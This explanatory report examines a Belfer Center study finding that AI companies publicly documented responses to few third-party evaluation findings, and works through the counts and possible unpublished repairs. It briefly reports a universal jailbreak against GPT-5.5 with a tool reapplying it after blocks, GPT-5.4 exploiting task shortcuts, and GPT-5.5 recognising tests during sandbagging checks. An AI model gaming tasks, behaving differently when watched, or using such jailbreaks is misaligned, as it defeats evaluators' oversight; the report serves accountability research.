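# The Belfer Center study of how AI companies respond to third-party evaluations

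## Outside testing of frontier AI models

The companies that build the most capable AI models test them before release, as do some outside organisations. These third-party evaluators are government institutes, university groups and specialist evaluation organisations. They look for dangerous abilities, weak safeguards and deceptive behaviour, and publish part of what they find. On 18 November 2026 the Belfer Center, a research centre for science and international affairs at Harvard, published *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, for which Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler searched the public record for company and government responses to such findings. Of 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk, 154 had no specific and proportionate response that the company had made public and tied to the finding. How serious this is depends on what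 the evaluators were testing and how much of their exchanges with companies becomes public.

### Models and testers

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier models as general-purpose models whose performance on a broad set of benchmarks is no more than a year behind the best. A model can therefore leave the frontier without changing. The paper defines the term by ability rather than by computing power or money spent, because ability bears more directly on risk. A developer is a company that trains a frontier model or substantially extends one, which excludes firms that only build products on somebody else's model.

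Auditors classify audits by the tester's relationship to the product. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on AI audit policy, describes three types. In a first-party audit, a company checks its own product. In a second-party audit, a party that has a contract with the company arranges the check. For example, a city that buys facial recognition software might hire someone to check it for bias. In a third-party audit, an independent body checks the product, usually against standards set in advance.

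AI companies and their testers use these terms more loosely. A developer often chooses the tester, signs a contract with it and pays it, and both still call the work third-party evaluation. *Outsider Oversight* warns that such work may not count as external, because the developer pays for it. Academics and journalists who test a public product without a contract are more independent, but by convention their work isn't considered an audit, and they mostly have the same access as any customer. The Belfer study drew on reports from government institutes, academia and evaluation organisations, so its count includes testers both with and without contracts.

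A contracted tester's independence depends on the terms of the contract. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI says that it offers to pay all its outside assessors, that some decline, and that no payment depends on the results. The assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, covers evaluators who work inside companies. It calls for rewards not to depend on findings, a condition OpenAI's terms meet. It also calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's right of approval.

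Five evaluators come up often. The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation in the British government's science department. It has been building up its testing since November 2023, when it was called the AI Safety Institute. It tests some models before release, mainly to see whether they could help with cyberattacks or with chemical or biological weapons. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI has since been renamed CAISSI, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes its remit as making voluntary agreements with developers and running unclassified tests for risks to national security. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed such agreements in May 2026, joining earlier partners, according to NIST's *CAISI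 Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

The other three are private organisations. METR measures how long a task AI agents can complete on their own, and studies whether models could automate AI research or sabotage their developers' work. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information about their internal use of AI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Apollo Research specialises in testing models for covert and deceptive actions. Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, tests models' hacking skills. The nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), which lists who tested what, includes Pattern Labs' work on evading detection, simulated network attacks and finding software vulnerabilities.

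### What the tests measure

A capability test measures whether a model can do something at all. AISI, for instance, hides a "flag" on a target computer and gives a model software tools to find it, and the model scores if it succeeds. The result depends heavily on the setup. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites an AISI test on simulated networks in which a tenfold larger budget of tokens (the units of text a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%. Scores were still rising at the largest budget tested, so they show only the minimum the model can do.

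Evaluations can also overestimate what a model can do. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at roughly 13 hours, meaning that the model succeeded at a given rate on tasks that take humans that long. Human reviewers then found that the model had succeeded on some tasks by exploiting shortcuts, and excluding those successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours.

In a safeguard test, the tester acts as an attacker to measure how well the protections around a model (refusal training, filters, monitoring and access limits) hold. AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single attack pattern that elicited forbidden cyber content across the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. They then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a tool that reapplied the pattern after each block.

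Some tests check whether a model misbehaves without being asked to. Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would underperform on purpose ("sandbagging") when high scores might lead the developer to remove an ability or block its release. It didn't, and answered correctly almost every time. But in 52% of those samples, its written reasoning showed clear signs that it had recognised a test, against none in the comparison runs. Good behaviour in a test the model recognises is weaker evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use.

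Evaluators often run capability tests on a version of the model without safeguards, which the public never gets, because a refusal hides the ability being tested. If a model refuses to design a pathogen, the tester doesn't learn whether it could have. That ability matters because safeguards sometimes fail, as in the GPT-5.5 case, and an attacker who gets past them can use it. OpenAI therefore gives some testers "helpful-only" models, which answer any request, however harmful. Testers without such a model may have to break the safeguards themselves, a method that the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists among its ways of drawing out ability.

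Judging a company's response to a test requires knowing whether the model was tested with its safeguards. An alarming capability result from a model without safeguards doesn't show that the product on sale is dangerous, and the company might sensibly respond by improving a filter and leaving the model unchanged. A broken safeguard on the released product is a more immediate problem.

### Safety frameworks and system cards

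A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model has them. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. *Evaluation Awareness*, a paper from the think tank IAPS, explains that all three tie decisions about release and safeguards to risk thresholds.

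The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, describes the usual two-stage procedure in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). The developer first tests whether the model crosses a capability threshold, such as substantial help with making a biological weapon. If it does, the developer adds safeguards, tests them, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Outsiders can contribute at either stage by checking the developer's tests, running their own with different methods, or supplying expertise the company lacks.

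The Belfer Center study used these policies to classify results, counting one as adverse if it might be a credible safety hazard under the developers' own frameworks. The study therefore didn't have to invent a standard, but its count depends on documents of uneven quality. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve of them and found many commitments too vague for anyone to predict a company's decisions or establish later whether it had kept its word. The frameworks have since become fuller, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and a clear statement of who decides.

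A system card, which some companies call a model card or model report, is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. It gives outsiders a partial view of how the company tested the model. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the documents for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, chosen because they were among the most detailed at the time, and found that each included some useful details the other two left out. Reporting on outside testers is even less consistent. According to Brundage and colleagues, some cards mention them only in general terms, and some companies use evaluators without naming them.

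### The life of a finding

Suppose that two weeks before a model's release, a contracted tester discovers a jailbreak that gets the model to plan break-ins to company networks. Only the tester and perhaps a handful of people at the developer know about it, because the model isn't public and the tester has signed a non-disclosure agreement. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get limited access, limited information and little time. AISI expects a light automated round to take one to two weeks, including the write-up, and full testing by experts to take several weeks.

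The tester then reports privately to the developer, which is easy under a contract. A researcher who finds the same jailbreak in a public product has to work out whom to tell, and reporting it can be risky. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that people who probe models may lose their access or face legal threats. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed twelve systems for reporting AI flaws and found that many AI researchers did not know OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. Only three of the twelve systems allowed anonymous reports. Recipients do not normally pass reports on, so if the jailbreak also works on models from three other companies, the researcher must write to each of them. The public does not see this correspondence unless one side releases it.

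The developer then decides whether to fix the problem. It might retrain the model, add a filter, restrict access or delay the release, or it might conclude that existing monitoring would catch the attack. This happens inside the company, so outsiders learn of a fix only if somebody announces it. The Belfer study counted only announcements that came from the company, described a specific measure and credited the finding. In the public record, a company that fixed the jailbreak without announcing it would look the same as one that ignored it.

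The public usually first learns of a finding when it is published in the tester's own report, in the developer's summary in the system card, or in both. The developer is involved in either version. Contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 treat the tester's work product and the contract terms as confidential, and they require the tester to submit any publication for written approval. OpenAI says that it reviews for confidentiality and accuracy, and METR, Apollo Research and Irregular have all published reports after such a review. One excerpt exempts academic work on versions already available to the public. For unreleased models, a count of published findings leaves out any that did not pass review.

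The order can differ. An independent researcher may publish first, and the developer may start work on a fix because of the publicity.

A retest would show whether the repair works, but retesting is probably the weakest step in the process. Brundage and colleagues write that, as of December 2025, outside assessments were one-off snapshots, and companies frequently updated their systems without giving evaluators access to reassess them. The public can follow this step only if the evaluator regains access and publishes again.

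Finally, a government may use the finding in guidance, in a rule, or in deciding what to buy. AISI is part of a government and exists partly to warn ministers, so officials can know about a jailbreak long before anyone else does. The Belfer study could count only uses that left a document behind, and there may be fewer of those in the United States. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report of a plan to transfer three senior officials from the US AI testing centre. By November, the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). On 24 November, however, it asked for public comment on a draft guidance document, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

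### Why outsiders test, and why companies need not answer

The main reason for outside testing is a conflict of interest. Developers want to release quickly and sell widely, but they also decide whether their own models are too dangerous to release. Brundage and colleagues point to pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early. They add that outsiders notice things a close-knit team overlooks, and that evaluators who see several companies' models can apply lessons from one company to another. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are developers, concedes that they may lack the data for tests in highly specialised or classified areas. Governments also want outside testing to help them anticipate developments in AI.

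Many of the people who make this case also do the testing. Staff of METR and Apollo Research co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, as did Casper, the Belfer study's first author. This is a reason for some caution about their claims about what testing can achieve, though the conflict of interest inside companies exists regardless of who points it out. However, AISI judged in its post that the science was too young for an outside test to certify a system as safe.

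*Why ai evaluation regimes are bad*, whose writer has worked with the campaign group ControlAI, argues that evaluations have no workable way of making AI safer, that they shift the burden of proof away from companies, and that the evaluators aren't independent. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. Apollo Research, itself an evaluator, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that the usual test of the finished model comes too late for dangers that arise while a company is using the model internally. It proposes giving evaluators the same access as employees.

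Better access would help testers learn more, but it would not by itself oblige anyone to act on what they find. Taking part is largely voluntary, and an evaluator that depends on a developer's goodwill for access to the next model has little leverage over that developer. The company also writes and interprets the framework for responding to a bad result, and can rewrite it. The Future of Life Institute, for example, urged Anthropic to reverse a retreat from its pause commitments in the third version of its policy. Some outside rules are emerging, but Charnock and colleagues point out that the European Union's code of practice, for one, calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. Where no rule requires a developer to respond, the evaluator's remaining means of pressure is publicity, which the developer often controls as well when the model is unreleased.

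## The Belfer Center's count of findings and company responses

The Belfer Center study is based on a search of public documents and covers only findings that had already become public. That search can answer only part of the study's broader opening question, whether AI companies act on the risks that outsiders identify.

### From 449 reports to 179 significant-risk findings

Casper and his co-authors identified 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models in 449 evaluation reports, which government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, and August 2026. A finding is a single result, so a report that describes a jailbreak and also measures how well the model finds software flaws contains at least two. The three kinds of publisher don't seem to include developers that test one another's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic have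 done. Brundage and colleagues list those tests among the recent advances in outside assessment.

The researchers classed 211 of the findings as adverse. An adverse finding had to be empirical, concern an identifiable model or developer, and describe something that might be a credible safety hazard under frontier developers' published safety frameworks. The other 909 findings were not necessarily reassuring, since they would include any alarming result about an unnamed model. AISI has published results of that sort. According to *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025), the institute reported on four leading models' cyber, chemical, biological and agent abilities, and on how well their safeguards held, without naming the models. Outsiders could not have traced a company's response to those findings.

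Safety frameworks are an awkward standard for judging the earliest reports. Anthropic published the first version of its framework in September 2023, six months into the study's period, so the researchers could judge the first findings only by later documents. It is also unclear from the abstract whether they judged each finding by the framework of the company concerned or by the frameworks as a group. The choice affects how they would judge findings about a developer that has no framework or whose framework doesn't cover the hazard.

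Of the 211 adverse findings, 179 also met criteria for significant risk. The researchers set these criteria in advance, which makes it harder to adjust them to get a particular result. But the criteria removed only 32 findings, so "significant-risk" is not much narrower than "adverse" in this study. The researchers had done most of the selection earlier, when they decided which results were hazards.

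Finally, they looked for a company response to each of the 179 and found no qualifying one for 154.

| Stage | Number | Share of the stage above | Share of all findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings in the 449 reports | 1,120 | – | 100% |
| Adverse findings | 211 | 18.8% | 18.8% |
| Significant-risk findings | 179 | 84.8% | 16.0% |
| Significant-risk findings without a qualifying response | 154 | 86.0% | 13.8% |

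The study's headline figure of 86.0% is 154 divided by 179, not the share of all outside findings that companies ignored. The same 154 cases make up 13.8% of all 1,120 findings. This does not mean that companies dealt with the other 86%. The researchers did not class most of those findings as hazards, and the abstract gives no company response rate for any finding outside the 179.

### What counted as a response

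A response counted only if it was a specific, proportionate mitigation that the company publicly documented and explicitly attributed to the finding. The abstract's examples of mitigations are a model change, a new safeguard and an access restriction. Twenty-five findings had a response that met these conditions.

The other 154 therefore include more than cases where the company said nothing. Suppose a university group publishes a jailbreak. The company might say nothing, reply that it is always improving its safeguards, or argue publicly that the result is wrong. It might add a filter and describe it in the next system card without mentioning the university. Or it might stay quiet while the university repeats its test and reports that the attack no longer works. None of these would meet the definition, and the abstract does not break down the 154 by reason.

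Human rights scholars use finer categories. *Company responses to human rights reports*, an empirical study, cites a 1996 article in which Stanley Cohen distinguished three ways governments react to criticism: official denial, an attack on the critic, and partial acknowledgement. Some governments did not react at all. A similar breakdown of the 154 would be useful, because a company that publicly disputes a finding has at least read it and given other people something to check.

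The requirement that a company credit the outside tester may lower the count the most. System cards are inconsistent about naming outside testers, and most of the tests they cite are internal. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards to the organisations that ran them, and 68% were internal. A company that seldom mentions outside testers will seldom credit them with a repair, even if it makes many.

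Still, the researchers could hardly have dropped the requirement for explicit credit. Developers release new models every few months, nearly always with changed safeguards. Without explicit credit, the researchers would have to guess whether a filter that appeared in June was related to a jailbreak published in April, and generous guesses would credit outside testers with almost every change. Even explicit credit doesn't prove that the test caused the repair, since the company's own staff may have found the same flaw.

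Proportionality is harder to judge, and the abstract doesn't define it. In the GPT-5.5 case, blocking only the exact wording of the attack would have been a specific measure, but most people would call it inadequate because AISI's experts had a tool that reapplied the pattern after every block. Capability findings are less clear-cut. If a tester reports that a model gives some help with virology and the company restricts those questions to verified researchers, whether that is enough depends on how dangerous one thinks the help was.

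The usual check on such judgements is to have two people classify the cases separately and report how often they agree. The abstract contains no agreement figure and no description of who classified what. This matters a little more than usual because Casper has worked with people whose findings a study like this counts. The Berkman Klein Center's profile page, *Stephen Casper*, lists a past residency at AISI. It isn't obvious which way that would bias him, since someone close to evaluators might want to show that their work has influence, or that companies ignore it and governments should step in.

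Moderate disagreement about what counts as a response would not change the result much. If a more lenient reader accepted 15 of the 154 as partial responses, the response rate would rise from 14% to 22%. If a stricter reader rejected 5 of the 25, it would fall to 11%.

### Uses by governments

The researchers also looked for policy uptake, which means documented use of a finding by a government or another policy body. They found it for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, or 19%. Only one case involved binding action, and the abstract does not identify it. The other cases may be as minor as a citation in a guidance document.

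The company response rate and the policy uptake rate aren't directly comparable, because the first is based on 179 findings and the second on 211. The company rate leaves out 32 adverse findings that fell short of significant risk. Across all 211, it would be between 12%, if companies answered none of those 32, and 27%, if they answered all of them. The 19% rate for policy uptake falls within that range, so these figures aren't enough to tell whether companies or policymakers took up findings more often.

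The number of significant-risk findings with both a company response and use in policy is also unknown. Even if all 40 cases of policy use fell among the 154 findings without a qualifying company response, 114 findings would remain, so the researchers found neither for at least 64% of the 179.

The count of 40 could understate or overstate influence. AISI can brief ministers without publishing anything, so officials may have known about many more of these findings and acted on some. A ministry can also cite a finding without changing anything.

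### Why a response might be missing

A company may have done nothing, perhaps because it judged the problem minor, disagreed with the tester, or had other priorities. This possibility makes the 154 alarming, and it must be true of some of them.

A company may also have repaired the problem without saying so, or without crediting the tester. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic writes that it can't share all the information relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. These reasons explain why a company would withhold the details of a filter, but they are a weaker excuse for the cases in this study. All 179 findings were already public, and the definition requires little technical detail. A company could say that it had added a filter after a named tester's report while revealing very little to an attacker.

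Other findings required no change to the released product. For example, an evaluator might have found a dangerous ability in a model without safeguards when the released version already blocked such requests. The company would have had nothing new to announce, and a safeguard it had installed earlier would not count as a response.

How often testers examined versions that differed from the released product probably depends on the year. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, published in March 2025, found that independent testers mostly examined models with their safeguards on, and suggested limited access to other versions as a possible reason. A company would struggle to argue that findings from that period had little to do with its product. Later testers had access to more versions. For GPT-5, according to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI gave outside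 assessors early checkpoints (versions saved during training) and the final release candidates. A flaw in an early checkpoint may have been gone by launch. Of the breakdowns the abstract omits, a split between findings about models with and without safeguards would probably help most in interpreting the 154 findings.

The Belfer researchers may also have missed some responses. Companies announce changes in system cards, blog posts, release notes and social media posts, so nobody can be sure of finding them all. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies disclose AI risks, collected documents through web searches, manual checks of company websites and an AI agent, and gave 178 companies the chance to correct the record. It still acknowledges that some documents may be missing. The Belfer study's abstract doesn't mention asking developers for corrections. If its researchers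 overlooked one qualifying response in five, the true number would be about 31 and the response rate 17%. Oversights on that scale matter much less than repairs that companies never announced.

### How many unpublished repairs it would take

The effect of unpublished repairs is easy to calculate. Let u be the share of the 154 findings that companies in fact fixed, and count the 25 documented responses as fixes too. The response rate is then

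(25 + 154u) / 179

If companies quietly fixed none of the 154 (u = 0), the rate is the published 14%. If they quietly fixed half, the 77 additional repairs bring the total to 102 and the rate to 57%. For the rate to exceed 50%, they must have quietly fixed at least 65, which puts u above 0.42. Each additional tenth of the 154 that they fixed raises the rate by 8.6 percentage points.

It is hard to estimate u directly. It may be easier to estimate how often a company that repairs something also announces the repair and credits the tester. If companies always did both, the 25 qualifying responses would mean 25 repairs. If they did both half the time, there were about 50 repairs, or 28% of the 179 findings. If they did both a quarter of the time, there were about 100, or 56%. So companies fixed more than half of the findings only if they announced the repair and credited the tester less than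 28% of the time.

A rate that low is quite believable, given how system cards treat outside testers, but so is a higher one, since crediting a respected tester takes little effort and makes the company look responsible. The published counts don't show whether companies fixed most of what outsiders found or hardly any of it.

Findings that needed no repair require a different adjustment, because they drop out of the total. Let n be their share of the 154. The rate among findings that did need a repair is

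(25 + 154u) / (179 − 154n)

The table gives the result for several combinations.

| Share of the 154 quietly fixed (u) | None needed no repair (n = 0) | A quarter needed no repair (n = 0.25) | Half needed no repair (n = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14% | 18% | 25% |
| 0.25 | 35% | 45% | 62% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 73% | 100% |

The top row shows how little the "no repair needed" defence raises the response rate by itself. Even if half of the 154 required nothing, companies would have answered only a quarter of the remaining findings. For the rate to reach 50% without any unpublished repairs, about 84% of the 154 must have needed no action. To bring the rate above half, u plus half of n must exceed 0.42. A finding that needed no repair therefore counts only half as much as an unpublished repair, so a company could defend its record better by pointing to actual fixes.

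The two explanations become much stronger in combination. With u and n both at 0.3, the rate is 54%, and neither value seems far-fetched.

All of these estimates also assume that the 25 documented responses worked. A company's announcement that it has added a filter is some evidence that the problem is gone, but a retest would be better evidence. If only 20 of the 25 responses had worked, the lowest estimate would be 11% instead of 14%.

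### Findings that nobody published

The calculation covers only published findings, but testers also share some findings only with the developer. For its Frontier Risk Report, for example, METR wrote a private report for each of the four participating companies as well as the public one. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but they had no editorial control over the public report.

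If there were 50 private findings of significant risk and companies had fixed all of them, the response rate would rise from 25 out of 179 to 75 out of 229, or 33%. If companies had fixed half of the 50, the rate would be 22%, and if they had fixed none, it would fall to 11%. It would take 129 private findings, all fixed, to bring the rate to 50%.

The repair rate for private findings depends on why they stayed private. A tester may have found a flaw before release, the developer may have corrected it, and neither may have thought a problem in an unreleased model worth publishing. In that case, private findings would have a higher repair rate than public ones. Alternatively, the developer may have used its contractual rights to withhold results that made it look bad, and those might be the ones it had not fixed.

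Having such rights doesn't mean that a company abuses them. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto publication of their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the METR reviewers made only minor changes after its comments and kept all their conclusions. Outsiders know this because the review includes a statement about redactions, but they may never learn that a report existed if a developer vetoes all of it.

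The share of findings that stay private could grow. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper about evaluators who work inside companies, assumes that they would give the developer their full private findings before anything is published. One disclosure option it considers is to publish the developer's name and the purpose and dates of a review, but none of the findings. That would give the public a little assurance and avoid security and legal risks, but it would add nothing to a count like the Belfer study's. Anthropic announced employee-like access for a team from METR in October 2026, after the study's period had ended. If such arrangements spread, a repeat of the study in two years could produce a quite different percentage even if companies treated findings as they do now.

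### Clusters and recent findings

The 179 findings aren't independent tests of how companies behave, because one report can contain several. If a report contains six adverse findings about a single model, the company probably makes one decision about how to respond, and that decision is counted six times. The abstract does not give the number of reports or companies behind the 179 findings. If each finding belongs to only one report, the 211 adverse findings came from at most 211 of the 449 reports, so more than half of the reports contained none.

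A few companies may dominate the result, in which case the overall rate would be a poor description of the industry. Suppose, as an invented example with the study's totals, that one developer answered 5 of its 120 findings and all the others together answered 20 of their 59. The overall rate would be 14%, as in the study, but the first developer's rate would be 4% and the others' combined rate would be 34%. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that the same few outside testers recur across developers, so their habits could also affect the figures, for instance if one of them always asks companies to credit its work.

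Clustering also makes the 86% figure less useful for predicting how a company will respond to the next finding, though it doesn't change the count of what happened between 2023 and 2026. If the 179 findings were independent, the usual margin of error would be about 5 points either way. If they instead came in groups of five, with a correlation of 0.5 between outcomes within a group, they would carry about as much information as 60 independent findings, and the margin would be about 9 points.

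The relationship between tester and developer varies too. METR worked in partnership with the developer on most of the evaluations listed in its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but it tested DeepSeek and Qwen models in June 2025 without company involvement. A developer that never agreed to a test has less reason to respond to the findings. Both of these Chinese developers have also released model weights for download. A company can't recall the copies people already have, so any fix has to wait for a later model.

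Some findings were also too recent to judge fairly. METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026, about two months before the end of the period covered by the Belfer researchers' sample of reports. A developer can add a filter in that time, but retraining a model and documenting the change may take longer. The abstract doesn't give an end date for the search for responses. If 30 of the 154 findings were too recent, leaving them out would raise the response rate only from 14% to 17%. Recency alone could explain most of the result only if outside testers had made most of their significant-risk findings in the last few months of a period of more than three years.

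Older findings have the opposite problem, since models go out of use quickly. The same list has GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. A developer that learns of a weakness in one model may correct it in the next and retire the first. The company might reasonably consider the weakness fixed, but the case would remain among the 154 unless the company credited the original finding in the new model's documents.

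### Whether an unpublished repair should count

The study is recent, so companies and other researchers have had little time to answer it in print. Before it appeared, OpenAI observed in its May 2026 playbook that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, prompting them as an ordinary user would. A company could therefore argue that some of the older findings came from poor tests. This argument has limited force against adverse findings, because a test that is too simple usually misses dangers, and a harmful answer to a plain question is evidence of a real danger.

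The more serious objection is that companies may have made repairs without publishing them. The likely reply is that nobody outside a company can verify an unpublished repair. The Belfer Center study's conclusion is consistent with this reply. It says there is limited public evidence that developers respond to outside findings "attributably and verifiably", which is a claim about the public record and remains true however many repairs went unpublished.

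The reply is a strong argument about accountability. The case for outside testing rests on companies' conflict of interest, so it would be odd to bring in outsiders to find the flaws and then rely on the company's word that it has fixed them. This problem has already arisen with GPT-5.5. *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), an article in the AI publication Transformer, reports that AISI could not properly test how well the final configuration of the model's safeguards worked. The article concludes that the public has only OpenAI's word that the model is safe to release, and adds that companies have no obligation to listen to the testers. Apollo Research, itself a tester, warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that even evaluators with inside access may achieve little if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

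But the reply doesn't make the 86% an estimate of how many dangers remain. To tell whether a jailbreak still works, one needs to know what the company did, including any repairs it didn't publish.

The reply also exposes a weakness in the study's definition. If verification is what matters, the best evidence of a repair is a retest by the outsider who found the flaw. But the definition requires the company itself to document the measure. A company's announcement that it had added a filter would therefore qualify even if nobody had tried the attack again, while a tester's published report that the flaw was gone would not. The definition measures whether companies publicly answer their critics, which is worth measuring but overlaps only partly with whether anyone has confirmed the repair.

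Asking companies and evaluators directly would be the quickest way to narrow the range of u. *Unmitigated?* suggests surveys and interviews to learn about practices that companies don't publish. The evaluators behind the 154 findings would be at least as useful to approach as the companies, because many of them will know whether the developer replied and whether the attack still works, though their contracts may prevent some from saying so.

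## Other studies of company documents, and a survey of companies

Other research groups have also read what AI companies publish, to learn who ran the tests, what companies promised to do about bad results, and how fully companies described their methods. None of them counted repairs, so their work can't establish how many of the 154 findings without a qualifying response were fixed anyway. It does help explain why a search of public documents turns up so few responses, and two studies of corporate disclosure suggest better ways to search.

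### Who tests, who pays and who publishes

The Belfer researchers started from outsiders' reports and looked for companies' reactions. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, starts from the companies' own documents. It traces who ran the 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and who funded the organisations that ran them. Developers ran 68% of the evaluations themselves, so the average card cited roughly five tests by the developer and two by outsiders.

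Developers funded some of the outsiders who helped to evaluate their models. Overall, the outsiders' funding came from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and was more concentrated than random allocation would produce. If one large funder lost interest in biological risk, testers might report fewer biological findings, which would lower a count like the Belfer study's even if no model had become safer. The researchers mapped funders and not findings, so their work doesn't show that testers soften their results. Someone could test for this by adding each tester's funders to the Belfer study's 1,120 findings and comparing the share of adverse findings across funders. The map also depends on what evaluators and funders disclose, so an undisclosed payment from a developer would make a tester look more independent than it is.

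For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies directly about financial ties. The index grades nine companies on 37 indicators, and the institute emailed them a 35-question survey on 20 April. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. The table combines the answers on outside testing with what the institute found in system cards.

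| Company and model | Outside testers named | Financial ties | How findings reach the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | AISI, CAISI, Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio and others | None with AISI, CAISI or METR; OpenAI offers all testers payment | Tester's report after OpenAI's approval, or OpenAI's system card; some stay internal |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Pays testers, whatever they conclude | Google DeepMind's own summary |
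| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | AISI | Not stated | Tester's report after Anthropic's review, or Anthropic's own summary |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio, Scale AI and others | Not stated | Not stated |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | None | – | – |

The last column matters most for the Belfer count. If Apollo Research finds a problem in Gemini before release and only Google DeepMind's summary mentions it, a search of evaluators' reports will miss both the problem and any fix. According to OpenAI's answers, some evaluators prefer to keep their full findings private, including AISI and CAISI for some of their work, so private findings are not always ones that a developer vetoed or wanted to hide.

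Outside tests can also come late. OpenAI answered that outside evaluators finished their tests only after the company had begun using the model widely itself. Fixing a problem at that point would protect customers, but it would not have protected the company's own systems in the meantime. Some tests don't happen at all. METR decided not to evaluate GPT-5.5 directly, partly because it lacked capacity. Outside evaluations typically take place when a company opts in or pays, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), so the supply of findings depends on companies as well as evaluators.

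The index also looked for reviews of developers' own tests by outside experts, and found no mention of any for the nine flagship models. Since about two-thirds of the evaluations in system cards are internal, readers probably have to trust the developer for most of the published evidence on these models. METR did review a section of Anthropic's risk report, so the lack of any mention in the flagship models' documents doesn't mean that such reviews never happen.

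### Limits that a finding could breach

A company will find it harder to dismiss a bad result if it has said in advance which results it would not accept. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* looked for such statements in 12 companies' policies. Researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI scored each policy on 65 weighted criteria, from 0% if the document didn't mention a point to 100% if it dealt with it fully. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

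No company's framework scored above 10% for measurable limits on its safeguards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. A tester who breaks the safeguards therefore can't show that the company has exceeded a published limit. The companies also scored 10% or less for using the results of adversarial testing to update their accounts of how serious harm might come about. OpenAI scored 25% for letting outsiders replicate its tests, which SaferAI gave for partial treatment with few details. All 12 companies scored zero for committing not to interfere with outsiders' findings.

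A zero here means that a company hasn't made the promise, not that it interferes with evaluators. Anthropic got a zero, yet it made no redactions when METR reviewed part of its risk report. A promise also doesn't guarantee disclosure. xAI's framework committed the company to sharing evaluation results, but it then released Grok 4 without a model card. The grades are better evidence of how few commitments outsiders can hold companies to than of which companies fix the problems outsiders find.

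Some of the grades are also out of date. SaferAI assessed Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which the company replaced in February 2026. The Future of Life Institute more recently criticized the lack of numerical thresholds too. Its agreement with SaferAI is only partly independent, because it used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence, though its own panel of seven experts did the grading. The overall rankings differ in places. SaferAI put Meta one percentage point above Google DeepMind, while the panel put Google DeepMind clearly ahead. SaferAI gave credit only for explicit commitments in one document, while the panel also considered testing, research and incidents.

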